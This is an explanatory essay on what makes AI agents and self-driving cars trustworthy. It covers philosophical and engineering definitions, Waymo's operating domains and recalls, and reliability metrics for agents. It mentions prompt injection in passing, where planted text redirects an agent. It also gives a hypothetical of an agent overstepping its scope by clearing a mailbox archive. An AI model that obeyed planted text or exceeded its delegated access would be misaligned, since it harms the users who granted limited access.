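# The trustworthiness of AI agents and autonomous vehicles in real-world use

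## What it means for an AI system to be trustworthy

An AI system is trustworthy when there are good grounds for relying on it to do a stated task under stated conditions. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, separate from how much people trust it, and people often trust a system more or less than is warranted. Philosophers, engineers and standards bodies have all tried to define trustworthiness, and AI systems that act without a person approving each step are a hard test of their definitions.

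Autonomous vehicles and AI agents both show the difficulty well. An autonomous vehicle is a car or truck driven by software. Companies such as Waymo carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. Engineers class these vehicles, along with drones and industrial robots, as cyber-physical systems, meaning machines whose software senses and acts on the physical world. An AI agent is a language-model system that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a browser, a database or a payment service. Online assistants that book travel or handle refunds work this way.

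### How the two systems work

Most autonomous vehicles repeat four stages many times a second: sensing, prediction, planning and control. In the sensing stage, cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) collect raw data, and neural networks turn the data into a list of objects, each with a position, size and speed. Prediction software then estimates where each object may go over the next few seconds. A cyclist ahead, for example, will probably ride straight on but may swing out around a parked van. Planning software compares possible paths for the car and picks one that makes progress, obeys traffic law and leaves enough room under the more likely predictions. Control software turns that path into steering, braking and acceleration. Some developers merge several stages into a single network that goes more or less directly from camera images to a path. This reduces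 the number of hand-offs between stages but makes it harder to find out afterwards where a mistake arose.

Cars vary widely in how much of the driving they do themselves. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six levels of driving automation in its J3016 standard.

| Level | What the software does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or steps in for a moment, as in emergency braking | Drives |
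| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road throughout and steps in unprompted |
| 3 | Does all the driving in limited conditions | May look away, but must take over on request |
| 4 | Does all the driving in limited conditions, and reaches a safe stop by itself if it cannot go on | Rides as a passenger |
| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a human could drive | Rides as a passenger |

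The important division is between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2, a human drives with the software's help, while from Level 3 upward the software does all the driving whenever it is switched on. Driverless taxis are Level 4. The levels describe how the driving is divided between human and software, not how well it is done, so a Level 2 car with an attentive driver may well be safer than a clumsy Level 4 shuttle.

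An AI agent has a looser structure. It is built around a language model, a neural network that developers first train to predict text and then train further to follow instructions and finish tasks. An ordinary program gives the model written instructions from the company running the service, the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model produces text, which can include tool calls, such as a search of a booking database. The program carries out each call, adds the result to the text so far and runs the model again. To move a flight to Thursday, an agent might repeat this loop a dozen times as it finds the booking, reads the fare rules, looks for seats, charges a card and sends a confirmation. If it misreads a fare rule, the mistake affects every later step, and some actions, especially payments, are hard to undo.

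Stettinger, Weissensteiner and Khastgir (2024), in *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High-Risk AI-Based Systems*, find that the robotics principle of sense-plan-act underlies the common definitions of AI. The principle fits both AI agents and autonomous vehicles. An agent senses by reading tool results and acts by making tool calls. Developers don't write down either system's behaviour in full. They choose the training data and the objective, and training sets the millions or billions of numbers that produce the behaviour. No line of code covers a cyclist carrying a ladder, for example, and nobody can list in advance everything the system will meet. Stettinger and colleagues use the term "open context" for surroundings so complex and unpredictable that they complicate validating a system.

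### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

People speak of trusting both their brakes and their sister, but the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished reliance from trust in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). On Baier's account, trusting someone means depending on their good will, while relying on them only means counting on their habits, fear or self-interest. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, for example, used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down or betrayed them. Similarly, a shopper who has stopped trusting the local shop after a poisoning can still rely on the shopkeeper's wish for profit.

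Nobody can trust a car by that test, and Ryan (2020) develops this point for AI in general in *In AI We Trust*. Ryan lists five components of trust between people: confidence in the other party, belief in its competence, vulnerability to its actions, the possibility of betrayal, and a motive on the other side, either good will or a sense of obligation. Ryan argues that AI can meet the first three but not the last two, because it has no feelings and cannot answer for its actions, so people can only rely on it. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh has suggested that people may still have a "quasi trust" in machines that seem to them like social partners, but Ryan considers this misplaced trust. A European Commission expert group proposed in 2019 that people should be able to trust the AI technology itself as well as its makers. Ryan thinks this draws responsibility away from the people who build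 and use the system.

That worry is reasonable, but even if Ryan is right about the word "trust", the engineering question of which machines merit reliance remains. Most technical writers use "trustworthy" to mean only that a machine merits reliance. Trust in Baier's full sense still applies among the people involved. For example, a passenger relies on the car and trusts the company to report its crashes honestly.

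One of Baier's examples applies to AI agents with little change. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, even if the motive was kind, because the parents handed over only the care of the child. When A trusts B with C, B has some discretion over C but not over anything else. If a user gives an agent access to a mailbox to find one invoice, and the agent goes on to clear out the archive, it has overstepped in the same way as the babysitter. This judgment doesn't depend on whether software can have good will.

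Researchers who study how people work with machines use "trust" more loosely than Baier. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines it as the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Trust in this sense is an attitude, while reliance is a behaviour, so an operator may trust an automatic controller and still leave it off for lack of time to engage it. Calibration, the match between a person's trust and the machine's real ability, matters most for safety. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground because its crew trusted the navigation system too much and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours after the system malfunctioned. Operators in some paper mills trusted automated controllers too little, rejected them, and lost much of their potential benefit. Well-calibrated trust is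 also specific to a function, so a user might sensibly let an agent search for flights but read the fare rules themselves.

Lee and See gathered much evidence that trust depends on things other than ability. A small fault with unpredictable effects lowers trust more than a large constant one. A formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy, while an informal one made it seem less so. Trust drops quickly once reliability falls below a threshold, which estimates place between 60% and 90%, depending on the system and the setting. User ratings and repeat business are therefore poor evidence that people should rely on a system. Lee and See advised designers to "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust", and acknowledged that this may sometimes mean choosing a simpler, less capable machine that its operators can understand.

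### The engineering definitions

Computer engineers approached the subject differently, through a joint committee on terminology that began work in 1980. That work led to a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* defines dependability as the "ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted" and treats trustworthiness as essentially the same goal. It defines trust as accepted dependence, which doesn't require good will and may be unthinking or even unwilling. Roughly, then, the less someone prepares for a system's failures, the more they trust it. A user who no longer reads an agent's emails before they are sent trusts the agent in this sense, even if the user would say otherwise in a survey.

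The same paper distinguishes three words that people often use interchangeably. A *failure* is an externally visible event in which the system's service departs from its intended function. An *error* is a wrong internal state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the cause, or presumed cause, of an error, and it can lie dormant for a long time.

Suppose a car's perception network was trained on data with almost no overturned trailers. This gap leaves a fault in the network that stays dormant until a trailer lies across the road ahead. The network then classifies the road as clear, which is an error. The error leads to a failure if the car drives into the trailer, but not if the radar detects the trailer and the car brakes. Similarly, the description of an AI agent's refund tool might not specify that amounts are in dollars (a fault). The agent enters 4500 for a $45 refund (an error), and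 the customer receives $4,500 (a failure) unless a spending limit blocks the call. The failure of one component is also a fault for any component that depends on it. For example, an outage at a payment service is an external fault for an agent that uses the service.

This scheme is harder to apply to learned systems. In ordinary software an engineer can often find and change the faulty line, but a fault in a neural network has no single location, so developers retrain the network and then have to check that nothing else has changed. Specifications are also a problem. Avižienis and colleagues judge failure against a system's function rather than its written specification, because the specification may be wrong or incomplete. They accept that people can therefore dispute whether a failure has occurred. Such disputes seldom matter for a lift, but they are central when a car waits forty seconds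 behind a double-parked van with an ambulance behind it.

The paper also offers an alternative definition, under which a system is dependable if it can avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. This definition allows for the fact that every system fails, but someone has to decide what is acceptable, which is the hard part. For example, the original requirement for a new US air traffic control system allowed a complete outage of 3 seconds per year. A new contract in 1994 relaxed that to 5 minutes, and the paper treats the original limit as a fault in the specification because it was unjustifiably strict.

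*Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary for information technology from the two main international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, defines the term as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". Verifiability here includes measurement and demonstration by objective evidence, which developers of dangerous machines often assemble into a structured argument called a safety case. A car could therefore be very safe and still not meet the definition, because nobody has yet driven it far enough to demonstrate its safety. The definition's weakness is its reliance on expectations, since stakeholders may expect too little and they expect different things. The passenger wants to arrive, the fleet owner wants the car to earn money, and the cyclist in the next lane never agreed to be involved.

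### Lists that differ, and properties that conflict

Organizations list different characteristics of trustworthiness. ISO/IEC list fifteen, from accountability to usability, and leave each sector to decide which apply. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists seven. In its *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), validity and reliability together are the base for safety, security and resilience, explainability and interpretability, privacy protection, and fairness, which includes controlling harmful bias. Accountability and transparency, which together make up the seventh characteristic, bear on all the others. The European expert group has seven requirements, which Stettinger and colleagues take as their starting point: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness and non-discrimination, social and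 environmental well-being, and accountability.

Safety is the only property in all of these lists and in that of Avižienis and colleagues. Fairness is a heading only in the NIST and European lists. Human control is a heading in the ISO/IEC list (as "controllability") and the European one. Reliability, which NIST treats as the base for the other characteristics, has no heading of its own in the European list. Maintainability, the ability to be repaired and modified, appears only in the 2004 paper, which is odd given how often AI developers update their models. The lists address different concerns, service outages in one case and fundamental rights in another. The lists can also change. The White House instructed NIST in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change, and a revision is under way, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence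 Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). NIST's planned guide for operators of power grids and similar services, the *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile*, will still use the framework's characteristics.

Awadid, Amokrane-Ferka and colleagues point out in *AI Systems Trustworthiness Assessment* (2024) that the attributes of trustworthiness share no common unit, so an assessor cannot simply add them up. Any overall score first has to convert each attribute to a scale that reflects some stakeholder's preferences. The paper also notes that an assessor can measure the attributes only once the developer has defined the domain in which the system will operate, and that this domain is vague for many AI prototypes.

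The attributes can also conflict with each other. Avižienis and colleagues write that availability, meaning readiness to give service, conflicts with both safety and confidentiality. A car that brakes for every drifting plastic bag is less likely to hit something in front but more likely to be hit from behind. A remote channel that lets the operator halt a fleet makes the cars safer in an emergency, but it is also a target for intruders. An agent that reads web pages and emails may come across text that an attacker has planted to redirect it, which is known as prompt injection. Blocking all outside text would prevent this attack, but the agent could then no longer do much of its job. NIST acknowledges that analysis can show whether such a trade-off exists and how large it is, but not how to resolve it, because that depends on the values at stake.

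### Two hard cases

An assistant that is right 99 times in 100 but gives no warning when it is wrong can cost its user more than a less accurate assistant that flags its mistakes. Avižienis and colleagues call a wrong answer given without warning an unsignaled failure. Suppose an unnoticed wrong answer costs the user $500, and checking an answer costs $2 and always catches the mistake. Over 100 answers, the first assistant costs $500 if the user checks nothing and $200 if the user checks everything. An assistant that is right only 95 times in 100 but flags all five mistakes costs $10, because the user checks only those five answers. Real warning mechanisms can miss mistakes and raise false alarms, but even if the weaker assistant flagged 40 answers, including all five mistakes, checking them would cost $80.

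A high success rate also makes silent mistakes harder to catch. In the experiments that Lee and See review, people whose only job was to monitor a machine noticed almost all its failures, while people who had other tasks did worse. Experienced pilots facing rare faults showed the same pattern. After 99 good answers, few users are still checking. Whether a missed mistake is tolerable depends on the stakes. Avižienis and colleagues call a failure minor when its harm is comparable to the benefit of correct service, and catastrophic when the harm is orders of magnitude greater. An assistant that is right 99 times in 100 is good enough if its one mistake is the wrong closing time for a museum, but not if it sends a house deposit to the wrong account.

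A car that never moves is safe but not trustworthy. It meets the ISO/IEC definition of safety, which requires only that a system not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. But it does not meet the ISO/IEC definition of reliability, which is performance as required, and NIST makes reliability a necessary condition for trustworthiness. A low crash count is therefore never enough by itself, and has to be judged against how much the car drove.

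Whether a car can stop safely depends on where it is. Avižienis and colleagues call a system fail-safe if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor. A failure that stops a car in its garage is minor, but one that stops it on a railway crossing is not, although the software may have done exactly the same thing. Whether staying still is a failure at all depends on the reason. If the developer has ruled out driving on ice, a car that stays parked on an icy morning is working correctly, but it has failed if it stays parked on a dry, clear morning with a passenger waiting.

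## The conditions a system is meant to work in

A claim that a system is trustworthy is incomplete until it includes the conditions the system is meant to work in. A car that stays parked on an icy morning has failed, unless its developer ruled out driving on ice. A city can learn little from a crash rate measured on dry suburban streets about how the same car will drive downtown in fog. Engineers state these conditions as limits (the operational design domain), as frequencies (the operational profile) and as sequences of events (scenarios).

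### Limits, frequencies and sequences

An automated system's operational design domain is the set of conditions its developer designed it to work in. California's legal definition, which appears in Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), includes geographic area, road type, speed range, weather and time of day, and allows for other limits.

An operational profile specifies how often things happen within a domain, which the domain itself does not. The software engineer John Musa set out the idea in 1993 for conventional software. The developer lists the non-overlapping operations that users will call for and gives each one a probability. Testers can then divide their effort roughly in proportion to use, so the failure rate they measure is close to the one users will experience.

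A scenario is a single sequence of events in which particular road users take particular actions. Developers replay scenarios in simulation and on test tracks. An imaginary driverless taxi service shows how the three descriptions of one city differ.

| Description | The same city |
|---|---|
| Domain | All streets inside the ring road, at any hour, in rain and fog but not in snow |
| Profile | Of every 10,000 junctions with traffic lights that a taxi crosses, 9,999 have working lights and one has dark lights |
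| Scenario | At 5:40 p.m., in drizzle, a taxi reaches a junction with dark lights. A bus on the left stops and waits. A cyclist on the right rides straight through |

The profile matters because a system's overall failure rate is the average of its failure rates in different situations, weighted by how often each situation arises. Suppose the taxi gets stuck once in 100,000 crossings when the lights work and once in 50 when they are dark. On an ordinary day it gets stuck about 12 times per million crossings. If a power cut darkens a third of the city's lights, the figure rises to about 6,700 per million, even though the software and the domain are the same.

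### How a domain is written down and widened

Waymo's written domain for California takes up four pages, two of them maps. Within the mapped area, it includes freeways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots and driveways, at any speed limit and any time of day. It includes all rain and fog, and the only weather it excludes is widespread snow or ice on the road.

The same document lets Waymo narrow these limits at any time, for some or all of its cars. Each car therefore has an outer limit that the regulator approved and an inner one that Waymo sets from day to day. The two can differ widely. The domain that California approved in March 2025 already included freeways, but Waymo only began running robotaxis on the state's freeways that November, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving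 cars* that freeways were open in five of Waymo's 13 US operating areas a year later.

A car can check some limits more easily than others. It can track its position and the time, so it can plan routes that stay on the map and within permitted hours. Checking the weather requires both forecasts and the car's own sensors. The road surface is harder still to check, because the car's sensors may detect its condition only on arrival. If a Waymo car meets conditions outside its limits, its software should bring it to a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable, stopped state.

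An autonomous car can detect a hazard and still fail to stop for it. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, detected that the water might be impassable, and continued at reduced speed. Waymo described the event in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator. That same day, Waymo began using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. This narrower operating domain was the interim remedy for the 3,791 recalled vehicles while engineers worked on a permanent one.

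Widening a domain takes longer. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides where driverless cars may operate, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) then reviews the company's plan for protecting passengers. The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that Waymo's domain covered San Francisco and part of San Mateo County in 2022. The DMV added parts of Los Angeles in January 2024, San José in March 2025, and further areas, including San Diego and Sacramento, in November 2025. The CPUC didn't approve passenger service for the November expansion until August 2026. The domain already included night driving and still excludes snow. Waymo considers its software "highly transferable" but validates it in each new area before removing the human driver, since evidence from one city doesn't automatically hold in another.

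### The school buses

An American school bus flashes red lights and extends a stop arm while children get on or off, and other drivers must stop until the signals end. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo cars began stopping for these buses but then driving on while the signals were still active.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had long included a feature that keeps cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated August 20 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. As a result, a car that had correctly stopped sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and moved off to clear the path.

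The first known case was on September 22. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company updated its fleet between November 5 and 17. In December it formally recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

The incidents continued after Waymo reassured the Austin school district about software updates in a letter of November 5. The district reported 19 incidents, five of them after the letter, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of those five cars may still have been waiting for the update, but that can't explain the incident on January 12, 2026. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for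 a bus in Austin. It sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Effectiveness of recall remedy for Waymo AVs passing stopped school buses* notes that most of the incidents reported in the agency's original investigation happened after the November 2025 fix. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and police don't cite every violation.

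Austin's school district had suggested a simpler remedy, keeping the cars off the road on school-day mornings and afternoons, and was still asking for it in January (Education Week, 2026). That restriction would have been crude, and commuters would have lost their rides. But it would have protected the children whichever part of the system was at fault, including the remote worker.

### The San Francisco power cut

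On December 20, 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that traffic lights went dark and Waymo cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's cars are designed to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, and they got through about 7,000 of them during the power failure, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). But the cars occasionally requested a remote check before proceeding, and Waymo couldn't keep up with the requests, Smart Cities Dive reported. Waymo eventually directed the fleet to pull over and returned the cars to their depots in waves. It also promised an update to make the cars more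 decisive at dark junctions.

Small overloads can cause long waits. Suppose ten remote workers can each answer one request a minute from cars that need help, or 600 an hour in total. At 500 requests an hour, few cars wait long. At 700, the backlog grows by 100 an hour, so after three hours 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes half an hour to reach a worker. The waiting cars may also block others. In San Francisco, some robotaxis blocked one another. Stanford CIS, a research center on internet law and policy, pointed out that such a jam is hard to clear if the company treats each car as independent.

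An operational profile like the one in the table would have missed this problem. One dark junction in 10,000 is an average, and it does not show that dark junctions tend to affect the whole fleet at once. Waymo's written domain does not specify how many cars can request help at the same time, although the cars depended on that help.

Excluding dark traffic lights from the domain would have made things worse, because every car in the blacked-out area would have had to stop at the first one it reached. A company can decide before a trip to keep its cars away from snow or freeways, but it also has to prepare them for conditions that arise during the trip.

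San Diego's transit agency cited the power cut when it opposed Waymo's expansion, arguing that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys. The CPUC's staff ruled the objection out of scope because road safety is the DMV's responsibility, though they asked Waymo how it would protect riders during disruptions. New California rules let emergency officials order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. This lets people outside the company shrink the domain in real time, provided the cars can still move.

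### Rare events or poor specification?

Waymo filed several more recalls in 2026, and most of them also concerned ordinary features of the road.

| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on past stopped school buses | Software update |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but did not stop for floodwater on faster roads | Narrower domain while Waymo develops a fix |
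| June 2026 | 3,871 | Drove into freeway construction zones | Freeway restrictions, then a software update |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Drove in closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving while Waymo develops a fix |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Moved off after losing sight of an officer who had stopped the car | Software update |

The construction-zone problem returned after Waymo thought it had fixed it. In April 2026 six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs, and on May 18 seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software, and began to return to freeways on June 25. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reported eleven more incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 9. On November 11 the California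 DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then suspended freeway service across the country. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

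Most of the situations in this record are common. School buses run every school day, and road works are routine. Only the blackout was unusual, and a large city can expect one eventually. A large fleet also encounters rare situations more often. In October 2025 Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so a situation that comes up once in a million miles would have come up about twice a week. After a single reported school-bus incident in Atlanta, NHTSA cited this mileage in judging that others had probably happened already.

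Poor specification is a better explanation, but listing more roads and weather would not have fixed the specification. Waymo rightly included school buses and road works in its domain, because a city taxi has to cope with both. But it had not specified what a car should do when two sensible rules conflict. At the school buses, the rule against impeding priority vehicles overrode the rule to stay stopped. In some of the construction zones, the cars put avoiding other freeway hazards ahead of staying out of closed lanes. Such conflicts are hard to list in advance. Forty kinds of situation can combine in 780 pairs, and the August 2025 release created a new conflict without adding a rule.

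Some failures have causes other than how the operating domain was specified. Some cars failed to recognize a construction zone, and the remote worker in Michigan gave a wrong answer to a clear question. A written domain records where a developer intends a system to work, but showing that the system does work there requires separate evidence.

### An assistant that accepts any request

A driverless taxi's domain starts with a map, but a general-purpose online assistant has no comparable starting point. Its developer could specify that it works in English, through a browser, for up to an hour at a time. Those limits would not restrict what users ask it to do, which could be rebooking a flight, contesting a parking fine or working out a dose of medicine for a sick cat.

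An operational profile is also hard to draw up. The company can count past requests, but users keep making new kinds of requests, and an attacker who plants text for the agent to read will choose an unusual input on purpose. The agent also can't easily tell when it is leaving its domain. A car can check its position against a map, but an agent has to interpret each request, and it may do so with the same model that would misinterpret it.

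One way developers can still set limits is to restrict the agent's tools. A refund agent, for example, might only be able to look up orders and pay out up to $100. Ordinary software carries out the tool calls and enforces the cap, so the cap holds even if the model has misread everything. Restricting tools is the closest equivalent to an autonomous vehicle's map boundary. It becomes less effective as the tools become more general, since a browser alone gives access to much of what a person can do online. Combining tools that are harmless on their own can also be dangerous. For example, an agent that can read private files and send email can leak the files.

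Another approach is to list the permitted tasks, test the agent on each, and have it pass everything else to a person. A short list makes an operational profile practical, because the company can count how often each task comes up. But some requests don't fit the list. For example, a customer asking for a refund on a kettle may mention that it burned a child, which matters more than the refund.

A developer can instead allow everything except stated exclusions, such as share trading or medical dosing. Waymo defines its domain this way for weather, excluding snow and ice. In both cases, the weakness is that anything the developer didn't think to exclude is allowed. Exclusions deep in the terms of service may also protect the company in a dispute more than they protect a user who never read them.

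The main objection to all these limits is that people want a general assistant because it is open-ended. Someone who could list every task in advance could buy a separate program for each, and help may be most valuable with an unexpected errand. This is a good argument against a short list of permitted tasks but a much weaker one against limits on actions, because an assistant can search and draft on any subject while payments, deletions and messages to strangers are capped or need the user's approval.

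A company can also let its agent attempt tasks that the company won't vouch for. It might publish measured failure rates for booking travel and processing invoices, and say that it has none for other tasks. Users could then rely on the agent for the tested tasks and check its work on the rest. But the agent would have to show them whether it was doing a tested task, because its answers may sound equally confident either way.

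## How the reliability of an AI agent is measured

Developers usually report an agent's performance as an average success rate, which is the share of test tasks it completes when run once on each. This average doesn't show how the failures are spread, which anyone deciding whether to rely on the agent needs to know.

### Two agents that score 90%

Suppose two agents each complete 90% of the same set of airline-booking tasks. One always completes the same 90% and always fails the rest, which might all involve a second airline. The other can do any of the tasks but has a 10% chance of failing on each attempt. If a tester runs each task once, the two agents get about the same score.

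Testers measure an AI agent's reliability by running it on the same tasks several times. They use two measures, each averaged over all the tasks. One, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. The other, pass^k, is the chance that all k succeed. *τ-bench* (2024), a set of simulated customer-service tasks, introduced pass^k because customers need an agent that works every time. The older measure, pass@k, suits programming, where automatic tests can pick out a working solution from several attempts.

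| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| pass@8 | 90% | Almost 100% |
| pass^8 | 90% | 43% |

The 43% is 0.9 to the eighth power. These two agents are the extremes, so any other agent that averages 90% has a pass^8 between 43% and 90%.

To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task n times, counts the successes, and calculates the share of possible sets of k runs that contain only successes. If four of five runs succeed, six of the ten possible pairs contain only successes, so that task's pass^2 is 0.6.

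Whether the steady or the erratic agent is better depends on who notices its failures. A developer who discovers that the steady agent can't handle a second airline can send those bookings to a person. Until then, those bookings fail every time, even if the customer tries again. A customer of the erratic agent can usually succeed on a second attempt, provided someone notices that the first one failed and can undo it. Running an agent twice and comparing the results will also expose many of the erratic agent's mistakes, but not a mistake that the steady agent repeats.

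OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on a single attempt but only 25% on all eight attempts, according to *Beyond pass@1* (2026). If it had had the same 61% chance on every task, it would have completed only about 2% of them on all eight attempts, so there were some tasks it did reliably.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested newer models on 507 business tasks, with 20 runs of each. Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 94% of the tasks, but its pass^20 was only 18%. GPT-6 Astra came fifth on average success, with 58%, and second on pass^20, with 47%, just behind Claude Opus 5. At least three models therefore had a higher average than GPT-6 Astra but a lower pass^20. Most of GPT-6 Astra's failures were on tasks that it failed repeatedly, which makes it much more like the steady agent than Kimi-K3 is. The pass^20 figures are slightly too high because the estimate gives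 partial credit for a task completed on 19 of 20 runs. GPT-5.2, for example, has a pass^20 of 12% but completed only 9% of the tasks on all 20 runs.

Some failures recur on almost every attempt, so running the agent again doesn't fix them. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, ran each task three times. In its "divert" category, the best agent got 11% of tasks right all three times, and 11 of the 13 agents got none right all three times.

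Even strong recent models are not fully reliable. According to OpenAI figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a spreadsheet-analysis benchmark correctly on all five attempts and got the other 37.5% wrong at least once.

Pass^k is more informative than an average, but it still summarizes a whole set of tasks in one number. An update that fixes ten tasks and breaks ten others may leave that number unchanged, even though it harms anyone who relied on the second ten. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore uses paired statistical tests to compare each task's results under the old and new conditions.

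### Errors over many steps

An agent has more chances to fail on a longer task. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, steps fail independently, and any failure ruins the task, an agent completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 95% per step, it completes a 20-step task 36% of the time. To complete a 100-step task 90% of the time, it needs a success rate of about 99.9% per step.

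The assumption that any failure ruins the task does not hold when an agent can recover from its mistakes. Suppose the agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine mistakes in ten. Then only 0.1% of steps cause lasting damage, and the agent completes the 100-step task 90% of the time. If it repairs only half its mistakes, the figure is 61%. An agent can recover only from mistakes it can notice and undo. A programming agent whose code fails a test gets an error message and can edit the code, but an agent that sends a refund to the wrong card may get a message confirming the payment, which does not reveal the mistake.

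Steps may also fail together instead of independently. If one task in 100 goes wrong at every step and the other 99 run perfectly, the success rate is 99% per task as well as per step. Failures also cluster when an early mistake, such as a misread fare rule, causes later ones. The task has already failed at the first mistake, but the later ones make the damage worse. For these reasons, a per-step rate is a poor guide to long tasks, and testers have to run the whole task.

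### Four dimensions of reliability

Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that this definition doesn't yet transfer to AI agents. It requires an agreed definition of failure, but it is unclear whether an agent has failed if it reaches the right result by an unsafe route. It also requires an operational profile and fixed operating conditions, and a general-purpose agent has neither. In the meantime, they propose twelve measures of behaviour that testers can compute now. They group these measures under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, four properties that recur in aviation, nuclear power, car safety and other fields.

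**Consistency** is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions. The main measure is outcome consistency. If p is the share of runs of a task that succeed, then

outcome consistency = the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

A task contributes 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The steady agent scores 1, and the erratic agent scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)², or 0.64. An agent that fails every task also scores 1, so the measure is useful only alongside a success rate. Running each task only a few times also inflates the score. With five runs per task, the erratic agent would average about 0.71, because many tasks would happen to succeed all five times.

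Other measures of consistency compare the actions an agent takes on each run, the order in which it takes them, and the time and money it uses. A company may care about cost even when every run succeeds. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a data-analysis agent that uses 1,000 tokens (the units of text that developers pay for) on one request and 50,000 on an identical one.

**Robustness** is whether an agent still works when conditions change in ways that shouldn't matter. Testers make tools fail, change the format of the data that tools return, and reword the instructions. For each type of change, they divide the agent's success rate under that change by its normal success rate, with the result capped at 1. When a search service returns an error, for example, a robust agent tries again or uses another service, while a brittle one may conclude that there were no results.

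**Predictability** is whether an agent can tell when it is likely to be wrong. Calibration measures whether its confidence matches its success rate. The tester sorts tasks into bands by the agent's stated confidence and computes

calibration = 1 − the sum over bands of (share of tasks in the band) × (gap between mean confidence and success rate)

An agent that states 90% confidence on every task but succeeds on 55% of them scores 0.65.

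Discrimination measures whether the agent is more confident when it is right. The tester takes every possible pair of one success and one failure and computes

discrimination = the share of pairs in which the success has the higher confidence

A discrimination score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. An agent can do well on calibration and badly on discrimination. If the steady and erratic agents both report 90% confidence on every task, both are perfectly calibrated, but their confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. The steady agent could score perfectly on both measures by reporting no confidence in bookings with a second airline and full confidence in the rest. The erratic agent's failures follow no such pattern, so to do the same it would have to notice each mistake after making it.

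The paper measures overall predictability with the Brier score, computed as 1 minus the average squared gap between the agent's confidence and the outcome (1 for a success, 0 for a failure). The score reflects both calibration and discrimination, but an agent can score high without discrimination. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence gets 0.91, even though its confidence is the same for its successes and its failures.

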